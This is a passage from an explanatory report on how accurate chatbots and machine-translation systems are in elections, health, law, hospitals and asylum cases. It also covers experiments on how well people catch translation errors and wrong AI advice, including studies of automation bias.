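Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the app, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit replied that the web version had given comparable results. Anthropic's objection is reasonable and applies to other audits too. De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of their six models and warn that voters may see different answers in the apps.

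All three election audits found ChatGPT more accurate than Claude, though they used different questions and graders. But in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, Claude gave far fewer false answers than ChatGPT. The models had changed in the meantime, but the task was also different, and a chatbot that is good at recognising hoaxes can still be poor at finding this year's registration deadline.

Accuracy also depends on how much the user asks for. States United, an American elections nonprofit, found no factual errors when it retested ChatGPT and Google's AI in three states in 2026. Yet CyberScoop reports that ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, written for *The Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six chatbots a larger task. They asked for guides listing every race and candidate for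 a particular address, and analysed more than 3,000 of them. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri that was not taking place. Many of the errors came from websites whose content appeared to be AI-generated.

### Health answers

Tiller and colleagues published an audit of health answers from five chatbots in *BMJ Open* in 2026. In February 2025 they put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. They rated about half of the 250 answers as problematic and about a fifth as highly problematic. They deliberately worded questions to draw out misinformation or unsafe advice, so the result is closer to NewsGuard's than to the EBU's. It shows how the chatbots of early 2025 responded to such questions in fields with a lot of false advice online, and it does not mean that half of ordinary health answers were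 bad.

### Why the percentages don't fit on one scale

An answer can fail some of these audits but pass others or fall outside their scope. If a voter asks how to vote by mail, for example, a chatbot might give the right deadline but no link, and not mention that the voter must sign the envelope. The EBU's journalists would record a significant sourcing problem. De la Fuente and colleagues would call the answer incomplete, because the ballot could be rejected without a signature. Forum AI would find no factual error, and NewsGuard would have no false claim to look for.

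| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Common news searches | Any significant problem, including sources | 45% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Known false claims | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Forum AI | Broad range of news topics | At least one factual error | 30% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten states | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
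| Gardner | Google autocomplete, voting rules | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |

Most of the large difference between the last two rows comes from incomplete answers. Without those answers, de la Fuente and colleagues' rate is 12%, close to Gardner's.

The choice of questions can matter more than the definition. The EBU's journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An auditor could have obtained almost any rate between these by choosing other questions. De la Fuente and colleagues also tested leading questions built on false claims about elections, and no model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time. NewsGuard's rates were at least seven times as high. Disputes about voting machines and ballot drop boxes have been in the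 news for years, so the web has many corrections. NewsGuard looks for claims that are spreading now and sometimes asks the chatbot outright to promote them.

The wording of a prompt also affects accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), which summarises an audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news, describes their accuracy as fragile when the prompt is imperfect. None of the audits in the table was designed to test follow-up questions.

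A company that wants to know how often its own chatbot misleads customers would do better to copy the method of de la Fuente and colleagues than to average these figures, which would reveal little. It would collect its customers' most common questions, then write complete answers and decide which omissions matter before testing the chatbot.

### Audits of hospital translations

An audit of translations has a clearer standard, because a bilingual reader can compare the translation with the original. In the best-known one, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2019, Khoong and colleagues evaluated Google Translate on 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions, 647 sentences in all. The Spanish translation was accurate for 92% of the sentences and the Chinese for 81%. Errors with the potential for clinically significant harm affected 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the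 Chinese ones.

A patient receives the whole set of instructions, though, and not one sentence. The average set had about 6.5 sentences. If harmful errors were independent of one another, the chance that a Chinese set contained at least one would be

$$1-0.92^{6.5}\approx0.42$$

For Spanish it would be about 12%. Real errors cluster in long or badly written instructions, so the true shares were probably lower. They must still have been well above 8% and 2%, unless nearly all the errors fell in a few sets.

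One of the Chinese translations turned an instruction to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, into an instruction to stop taking soybean. The sentence is grammatical, and a patient might follow it while still taking a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding. "Potential for harm" is a clinician's judgement about what could happen if the patient relied on the text alone. The study did not observe what patients did at home, and some of them would have had a nurse or relative explain the instructions.

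In 2021, Taira and colleagues tested more languages, asking speakers of seven to judge Google's translations of 20 common discharge phrases. The meaning was preserved in 94% of the Spanish translations but only 55% of the Armenian ones. In one Armenian translation, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile. This error is more famous than the soybean error but far less dangerous, because nobody would act on it.

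These figures are out of date, because Google has since replaced the system and hospitals can also use general LLMs. In 2024, Brewster and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on 20 sets of pediatric discharge instructions. Both tools did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese, but worse in Haitian Creole. So average quality has improved in languages with plenty of training text, but a hospital that serves Haitian families still can't rely on results from Spanish.

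Such a study, with only 20 sets of instructions, also provides little information about rare errors. If one set in 50 contained a dangerous mistake, the chance of finding none among 20 would be $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. Good results in Spanish are therefore compatible with an error rate that would harm several patients a year in a busy emergency department. Experiments covered later have tested whether a physician would notice such a mistake without reading the patient's language.

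### Chatbot errors that reached a court

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot involves Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for flights to the funeral on the airline's website. The site's chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

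No one checked the chatbot's answer before Moffatt saw it, and the only way to verify it was to read the linked page. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have done so, and that the airline was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer has no reason to suspect that one part is less accurate than another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

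The false answer Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt may not have been an AI hallucination, although the case is often described as one. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answer could have been a prepared reply that an employee had written badly or failed to update. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any to decide who should pay.

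In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline over an injury from a serving cart. The New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research the case in early 2023, and it produced several court decisions that supported Mata but did not exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. That answer could not verify the decision because it came from the same model that had produced the citation. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without looking up the cases.

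Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases that the opposing lawyers, Schwartz and LoDuca, had cited and couldn't find them. ChatGPT had invented the cases, and when the court asked for copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted texts that it had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He faulted them for submitting the citations unchecked and standing by them after others had questioned them, but did not object to the use of AI as such.

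Many lawyers, and many people who represent themselves, have since done the same. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods, which had grown to several hundred cases by the end of 2025. It counts only errors that someone caught and a judge then wrote about. Nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed, or how many AI-assisted filings contained none, so the count can't give an error rate. Its growth may reflect more use of AI, more careless use, or judges and opponents who have learned to look for these errors.

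Courts are unusually good at catching fabricated citations because a lawyer can look one up in minutes and the other side has a strong reason to check. When a patient asks a chatbot about a dose, no opposing party checks the answer.

### Translation errors in policing and asylum

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post, *Haaretz* reported. He had posted a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's automatic system translated this into Hebrew as "attack them". Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photo seemed to confirm the mistranslation. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, although any reader of Arabic could have corrected the error at once. The police released the man after several hours of questioning, and Facebook apologised. Its system was an older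 type of neural network, not a transformer, but any system's translation would have needed the same check.

A traffic stop in Kansas that September led to a court ruling. A state trooper who spoke little Spanish used Google Translate to talk to the driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, and to ask for permission to search the car. The program produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which literally means "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora appeared to agree, and the trooper found a large quantity of drugs. No interpreter took part, and the trooper couldn't judge the translated question or how well the driver had understood it.

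The stop had been recorded, so interpreters could check the exact words afterwards in court. In 2018 the judge ruled that Cruz-Zamora had not given valid consent, rejected the government's argument that the trooper had relied on the translation in good faith, and excluded the drugs as evidence. The error therefore hurt the prosecution, whereas in most settings such errors harm the person who needed the translation.

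In 2023, Andrew Deck described in the magazine *Rest of World* how a translation error affected a woman from Afghanistan who had applied for asylum in the United States. She had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement, translated from Pashto, referred to "we". A judge took this as a contradiction and denied her claim. The translator Uma Mirkhail later compared the documents and found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we".

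The account relies mainly on Mirkhail and is weaker evidence than a published ruling. But it describes an error that someone reading only the English could not have found, because "we" was grammatical and made sense in the story. The judge noticed that the two accounts differed but attributed the difference to the applicant instead of the translation.

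## Experiments with people checking translations

Only someone who could read both languages was able to find the error in the asylum statement. Experiments have likewise found that the translation errors people catch depend on which text they can read, and that people who read both texts still miss many errors.

### What each reader can detect

Take the German leaflet about tablets again. A German pharmacist who knows no English can read only the source, an English patient can read only the translation, and a bilingual nurse can read both. Without further help, they could in principle detect these errors:

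| Error in the English text | Pharmacist | Patient | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if you become a fever" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "after eating" instead of "before eating" | No | No | Yes |
| The sentence about fever is missing | Perhaps, from the length | No | Yes |
| A dose of 500 mg has become 50 mg | Yes, from the digits | Only if the dose looks odd | Yes |

A doctor who sends a patient home with instructions translated into Chinese knows what the text should say but can usually compare little more than the numbers.

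### Museum visitors reading English translations

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested how much knowing the source language helps people check translations. At a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read four Spanish messages about where she had been, each with an English translation. For each message, they judged whether the translation seemed correct and chose which of two pictures matched it. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained planted errors.

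In one message, the woman says she looked at a string instrument in a display case. A planted fluency error turned this into "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", which is odd but still leads to the right picture. In another, she says she stepped on letters and signs in many languages. One picture showed a floor covered with writing and the other a wall of sticky notes. A planted adequacy error changed "I stepped on" to "Write", which wrongly suggested the sticky notes. Some visitors instead saw adequacy errors that didn't affect the choice.

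| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Misleading errors lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

"Noticed" means the group rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones. The result for people with no Spanish is surprising because native English speakers had spotted the fluency errors in an earlier check of the materials. Xiao and colleagues think these visitors relied on the translations because they could not assess them, not because they believed they were correct. But only about 21 people without Spanish saw each type of error, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to notice it.

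The visitors who knew some Spanish provide stronger evidence. They noticed awkward English but not a changed meaning, even with the Spanish sentence in front of them. The type of error did not significantly affect visitors' confidence in their choice.

After each choice, visitors learned whether it was right. At the end, they rated how willing they were to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after harmless fluency errors. These differences are small, but they suggest that clumsy wording reduces trust in a system at least as much as a fluent error that misleads people. The stakes were low, and people who volunteer for a language experiment may read more carefully than most users.

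### English speakers judging Spanish translations

For *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer. Bilingual annotators had judged half the translations good enough to share. Participants made each decision once without help and again with one of four kinds of feedback.

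Suppose the English says that some patients have very mild symptoms, but the Spanish says very severe. The feedback might look like this:

- Error highlights: a quality estimation model marks the Spanish word for "severe".
- LLM explanation: a language model comments in English on the quality of the translation.
- *Back-translation*: Google Translate turns the Spanish back into English, and the participant reads "very severe symptoms".
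- Question-and-answer table: a language model asks "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?" and answers from both the original and the back-translation. The table shows the answers in blue if they differ.

| Feedback | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Good translations approved | Bad translations caught | Right decisions changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |
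| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| LLM explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |

People who used the question-and-answer table had the highest final accuracy, but they also had the highest accuracy at the start. Back-translation improved decisions by 11.3 percentage points and the table by 10.6, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The table is built on a back-translation, so the two methods share some weaknesses.

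Highlights did worst, and the improvement from them was not statistically significant. One participant complained that highlights were pointless without knowing what the marked words meant. A bilingual reader could make more use of them.

Ki and colleagues define over-reliance as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the feedback. LLM explanations look less dangerous in their detailed counts than the 13.3% rate suggests. Of the 48 decisions that changed from right to wrong after explanations, 31 sent a good translation to a reviewer. The other 17 approved a bad translation that the participant had first rejected. Back-translation led to 16 such approvals, highlights to 16 and the table to 12, so the additional harm from explanations was mostly unnecessary review.

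Without feedback, participants approved 73% of the good translations and caught 51% of the bad ones. Even with the table, they approved nearly a third of the bad ones. If 10 of every 100 translations were bad, people using the table would approve about 76 good translations and 3 bad ones, so 4% of the approved translations would be bad, compared with 10% of all the translations. They would also send about 14 good translations to a bilingual reviewer. That may be a sensible filter for messages between neighbours, but it would let through too many bad leaflets for a hospital pharmacy.

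These rates come from short sentences with artificial errors. Most of the bad translations contained one clear change, omission or addition, which back-translation is well suited to expose.

### Physicians deciding what to give a patient

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged each translation's accuracy and clinical risk. Then 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either back-translation (35 physicians) or quality estimation (30).

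The quality estimation model output one of three messages: the translation's meaning was consistent with the source, the translation retained most of the meaning, or it preserved only some of it. Physicians could read these messages, unlike highlights on foreign words, but the messages did not show where an error was.

The main measure was *confidence-weighted accuracy*, which rewards people for being confident when they are right and penalises them for being confident when they are wrong. If a physician decides on $S$ sentences with confidence $c_s$ from 1 to 5,

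$$\text{CWA}=\frac{100}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} d_s\,\frac{c_s}{5}$$

where $d_s$ is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. Two right decisions at confidence 5 and one wrong decision at confidence 2 give 100 × (1 + 1 − 0.4)/3, or about 53.

Quality estimation raised the physicians' average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. Physicians who saw back-translations were much better at catching errors with a higher clinical risk, and those who saw quality estimates were better at recognising adequate translations. Fifteen of the 28 translations were adequate, and the score gave no extra weight to the dangerous ones.

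One sentence told a patient to start two antibiotics, doxycycline 100 mg twice a day and Keflex 500 mg four times a day, each for seven days. The bilingual physicians judged the Chinese translation inaccurate and its clinical risk high, so the right decision was to withhold it. Of the physicians using back-translation, 33 of 35 (94%) withheld it, compared with 16 of 30 (53%) of those using quality estimation.

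The quality estimate explains much of this gap. Only two translations in the study had a risk rated "high", and the model rated both as retaining most of the meaning. A translated medication instruction can have most of its words right but be wrong about the one detail that matters, and the message did not show physicians which detail that was. A back-translation at least gives physicians the drug names, doses and frequencies in English, so they can compare them with the original.

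The other high-risk sentence said that surgeons had drained the patient's knee. With back-translation, 91% of people decided correctly, compared with 37% with quality estimation. The gap was smaller, 97% to 80%, for a sentence about epilepsy drugs whose translation contained a life-threatening error and received the model's lowest rating. Neither method helped much with a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, on which 31% decided correctly with back-translation and 23% with quality estimation.

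Back-translation may succeed partly by making physicians suspicious of translations in general. One sentence was about a patient who had been in hospital after fainting when staff placed an IV. Its translation back into English read, "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." A physician can't tell whether the clumsy wording was already in the Chinese or was introduced in the translation back. Someone who rejected every translation would catch all the dangerous errors but would also withhold every good translation. When the instructions are for two antibiotics, however, calling an interpreter unnecessarily is a much smaller mistake than a wrong dose.

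### How back-translation can hide an error

Suppose a doctor writes "Change the dressing every day" and a system translates it into German as "Wechseln Sie das Dressing jeden Tag." In German, "Dressing" means salad dressing, and a wound dressing is a "Verband". If the German is translated back into English, the result is exactly what the doctor wrote. The error doesn't show because the English word "dressing" has both meanings, which is also what caused the mistranslation.

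The decoder can also repair an error, because it tends to produce likely sentences. If the foreign text contains a strange word or leaves out an obvious one, the English back-translation may make more sense than the text the patient receives. Asking a chatbot for the back-translation in the same conversation adds a further risk, because the original is still in the model's input and the model can copy from it.

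In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) demonstrated such repairs with operator manuals for farm machinery. He planted single errors in translations into 24 languages, such as a changed number, a removed "not" or a "must" weakened to "should". He then had EuroLLM, a small open model, translate the text back into English, before and after the model was fine-tuned on one manufacturer's manuals. The fine-tuned version hid many errors that the original had shown, especially weakened obligations, while scoring higher for translation quality.

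This is probably because the same passages recur across manuals. In the two manuals used for testing, 69% and 42% of the passages also appeared word for word in the manuals used for training. A model that has learned the usual English sentence can write "must" even when the translation it is given means "should". A company that improves its back-translator in this way could make its checks worse.

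Oksanen also trained the same model to compare the English and the translation directly. This version detected most of the planted errors but did poorly on those involving units, and most of its warnings about real Finnish translations were false alarms. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters, so its error rates are weak evidence about larger models. Any back-translator that has learned the original text too well could still conceal errors in this way.

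Back-translation can also make people overconfident. In an older experiment with 52 users, which Oksanen summarises, it raised their confidence in their translations without improving the quality.

### Can readers find errors without the source?

Picinini and Castilho's experiment in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) seems to contradict the museum results. Four professional translators marked errors in Brazilian Portuguese translations of English travel reviews and eBay help pages. They first saw only the Portuguese, then checked the same texts a week later with the English beside them. Picinini and Castilho classified 325 of the 333 reported errors, or 98%, as detectable from the translation alone.

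Unlike museum visitors, the evaluators knew both languages and had long experience with this kind of text. A translator who sees a clumsy Portuguese phrase can often guess the English behind it and work out what went wrong. On an eBay page, for example, "hóspede" means a hotel guest. A translator would recognise the English "guest" at once, but a customer might find the word odd without knowing what it should have been.

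Context also helped the translators, who had whole documents, while the museum visitors had single sentences. In a review of the Great Wall of China, one system used three Portuguese words for "wall", including the word for the wall of a room. Someone who reads the whole review can see the inconsistency, but someone who reads only "this is very rare in other sections of the wall" would have no reason to suspect the wrong word if it happened to fit that sentence.

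The definition of detection probably matters most, because the 98% is the share of reported errors that could be found without the source, not the share that a given reader would find. One translator marked 6 errors in a text without the English source and 17 with it. Another marked 29 errors in a different text without the English and 13 with it, so some of the 29 may have been false alarms. For the first text, the four translators together marked 95 errors without the English and 114 with it. The 98% also excludes errors that nobody reported.

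The studies also used different types of error. Xiao and colleagues chose adequacy errors that fitted the situation, so an English reader had little chance of finding them. Picinini and Castilho used the errors that two commercial systems made in February 2024, many of which were visible without the source text. The eight that could be found only by checking the source included "steep" translated as "incredible" and a missing sentence, "You need an eBay account to bid on an auction item." Six of the eight were major errors.

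The results are therefore compatible. Professionals can find many ordinary errors by reading a whole translation carefully, but a lay reader shouldn't expect to find 98% of them. The figure may also fall as systems become more fluent. Suppose a system makes 98 errors that a reader could detect without the source and 2 that a reader couldn't. If a new version removes 90 of the detectable errors and neither of the others, the translation is much better, but the detectable share drops from 98% to 80%.

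### What professional post-editors correct and miss

Post-editors can read both the source and the translation, so in principle they can find every error. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* by having 24 professional translators correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as swapped numbers, a missing negation and wrong acronyms. Some translators worked on plain text, while others saw suspected errors highlighted.

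The six translators who worked without highlights each had 13 planted errors to find, and together they changed only 34 of the 78 (44%). Translators with highlights changed between 60% and 63%. Swapped numbers and a missing negation can be seen by comparing the texts, yet only one of the six translators without highlights changed the swapped numbers, and three changed the passage with the missing negation.

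The highlights came from three sources: xCOMET (the quality estimation model used by Ki and colleagues), the translation model's own uncertainty, and agreement among other professionals who had edited the texts earlier. The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet translators changed only 60% of them, perhaps because many other highlights were false alarms. Several translators called the highlights distracting or inaccurate.

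Highlighting may also cause problems when it misses an error. xCOMET didn't mark one planted addition. All six translators working without highlights dealt with it, but only three of the six using xCOMET did. These numbers are far too small to prove that people trusted the unmarked text, but that would be a natural reaction.

Highlights had no consistent effect on the other errors. Independent annotators counted the major errors in a sample of the texts before and after editing:

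| Version | Major errors, Italian | Major errors, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Edited with xCOMET highlights | 28 | 30 |
| Edited with uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |
| Edited with highlights from other professionals | 6 | 32 |

Only three translators worked with each version in each language, so individual differences could easily explain the contradictions between the columns. Every group left some major errors in the translations. Most translators who had highlights said the highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for planted errors suggest that the highlights did help.

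Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, also counted the errors that people introduce. Two groups edited French machine translations of English abstracts about language technology. The first were researchers in that field, who edited abstracts of their own publications. The second were four people, including translators, students and teachers. The table covers the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, with percentages recalculated as shares of the errors in the machine translations.

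| Outcome | Researchers | Translators, students and teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Error changed, but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Error left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New error introduced | 33 | 26 |
| Total errors after editing | 131 | 190 |

The researchers corrected more because they knew the terminology and what their own abstracts were supposed to say. But they also changed more passages that were already correct, and a quarter of the errors in their finished texts were new. Their edits contained more omissions and other changes of meaning, while the mixed group made more mistakes in language and terminology. The mixed group is too small to represent professional translators, and all of its critical errors were in one edited text.

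Minder and colleagues compared three translation systems on a small number of abstracts. DeepL's raw translations scored highest, but after editing, Systran's scored higher than DeepL's, at 89.7 against 84.5. About a quarter of DeepL's errors affected the content, compared with a tenth of Systran's, which had more language errors. Post-editors may have improved the Systran texts more because awkward language is easier to notice than a changed meaning in a fluent sentence. With so few abstracts, the difference could also come from the texts or the editors.

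There is less evidence on time pressure. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the text. But those translators chose their own pace, so the result doesn't show what happens when an agency allows only half the time a careful translator normally takes. Testing that would require assigning deadlines at random. On a scale from 0 to 10, Picinini and Castilho's evaluators rated the time needed at 3.75 without the source and 6.5 with it. These ratings suggest that a translator in a hurry could save much of that time by reading only the translation. This is a likely shortcut, and it would miss the errors that only the source reveals.

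## Experiments with people checking chatbot answers

A bilingual checker can compare a translation with its source, but many chatbot answers have no source text, so the checker has to already know the subject, look the answer up or work it out themselves. Most experiments on this kind of checking come from medicine, where experts can settle the right answer in advance and researchers can plant errors in a model's advice.

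### Automation bias and its two forms

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output too readily or to overlook what it missed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to.

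Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how to treat an infection. If the chatbot recommends penicillin and the doctor prescribes it even though the patient's chart lists a penicillin allergy, the doctor has made a commission error. If the chatbot doesn't mention a follow-up test the patient needs and the doctor never orders it, the doctor has made an omission error.

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people in flight simulators. Some shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong, and some missed problems that the automated system had failed to report. Unlike a warning light, a chatbot writes fluent paragraphs that include reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* says this plausibly makes the bias stronger,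 but reports finding no study that tested the idea directly.

### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations. The other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

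| Average over all six cases | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the last column had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the share of right diagnoses in the other three, $x$, follows from

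$$\frac{90.5+x}{2}=76.1\qquad x\approx 61.7$$

Under that assumption, most physicians still reached the right diagnosis when the advice was wrong, but the failure rate rose from about 10% to 38%. The assumption may not hold, because a physician who noticed one planted error could have started to distrust the correct advice too.

The trial had no group that worked without AI. Physicians in the second group received three wrong recommendations and three fewer correct ones, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the missing correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another simulated study, suggests that wrong advice is also harmful in itself, because incorrect recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals below what they had achieved unaided.

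### How much expertise protects

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of experience among 27 radiologists. The radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, and for each one they saw a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

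| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that measured only average performance with a reliable system would hardly notice the value of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. But the suggestions came from the researchers, not a chatbot, and 30% of them were wrong, an error rate that few hospitals would accept in a system they kept using.

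*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found less automation bias among people with more training. In the study, 20 radiology residents received written descriptions of breast-imaging cases together with AI risk estimates. The odds of automation bias among residents with more training were 0.09 times those of the others. If the less trained residents had shown the bias in half their decisions, the more trained ones would have shown it in about 8%. Because the study included only 20 residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

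### Evidence against a general bias

Not every study finds automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), Ziadeh and Knoche compared experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations, most of which were not chatbots. Nine studies found evidence of the bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited crowd workers for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the outcome. The four studies that did not find the bias all had experts do tasks that matched their jobs, and the studies that found it under similar conditions found a much weaker effect.

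Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the bias in experiments comes from people who have little reason to check. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks and in how hard the predictions were. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed many wrong suggestions even in a familiar task, so doing their usual work does not guarantee that people will check carefully.

A low rate of harm can also reflect a low rate of errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI system in which pathologists adopted a wrong prediction and lost accuracy in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate of harm when it was wrong was 10%. That is still far lower than the radiologists' rate, and it is good evidence that specialists often resist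 wrong advice about an image they can examine themselves.

People can also rely on a model too little. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for cases that general practitioners had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average and left out many appropriate steps it had recommended. Adding every recommendation the model gave them would have raised their plans' scores above those of the model's own answers.

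### How often the tool fails, and on what

Chatbots can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failures on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool more than failures on hard tasks do. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. Participants saw it fail one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them $0.50.

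| Failures seen | Average bid | Value at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column multiplies $0.50 by the success rate participants had seen. Their bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20, so they responded only weakly to the error rate. They also bid too little for the best version, although some caution made sense because they now had to write the prompts themselves. Participants bid an average of $0.23 after seeing failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

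Participants in this experiment learned of every failure, so it measures how people react to errors they know about. A user who never discovers a chatbot's false answers has even less reason to reduce their reliance on it.

### Judging answers outside one's own field

People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*, using questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants in this study believed the model was probably right, because they knew it was usually but not always right.

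In the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four two-choice questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

Participants showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, so it made them more confident even in wrong answers.

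Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but participants who read them did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this second analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

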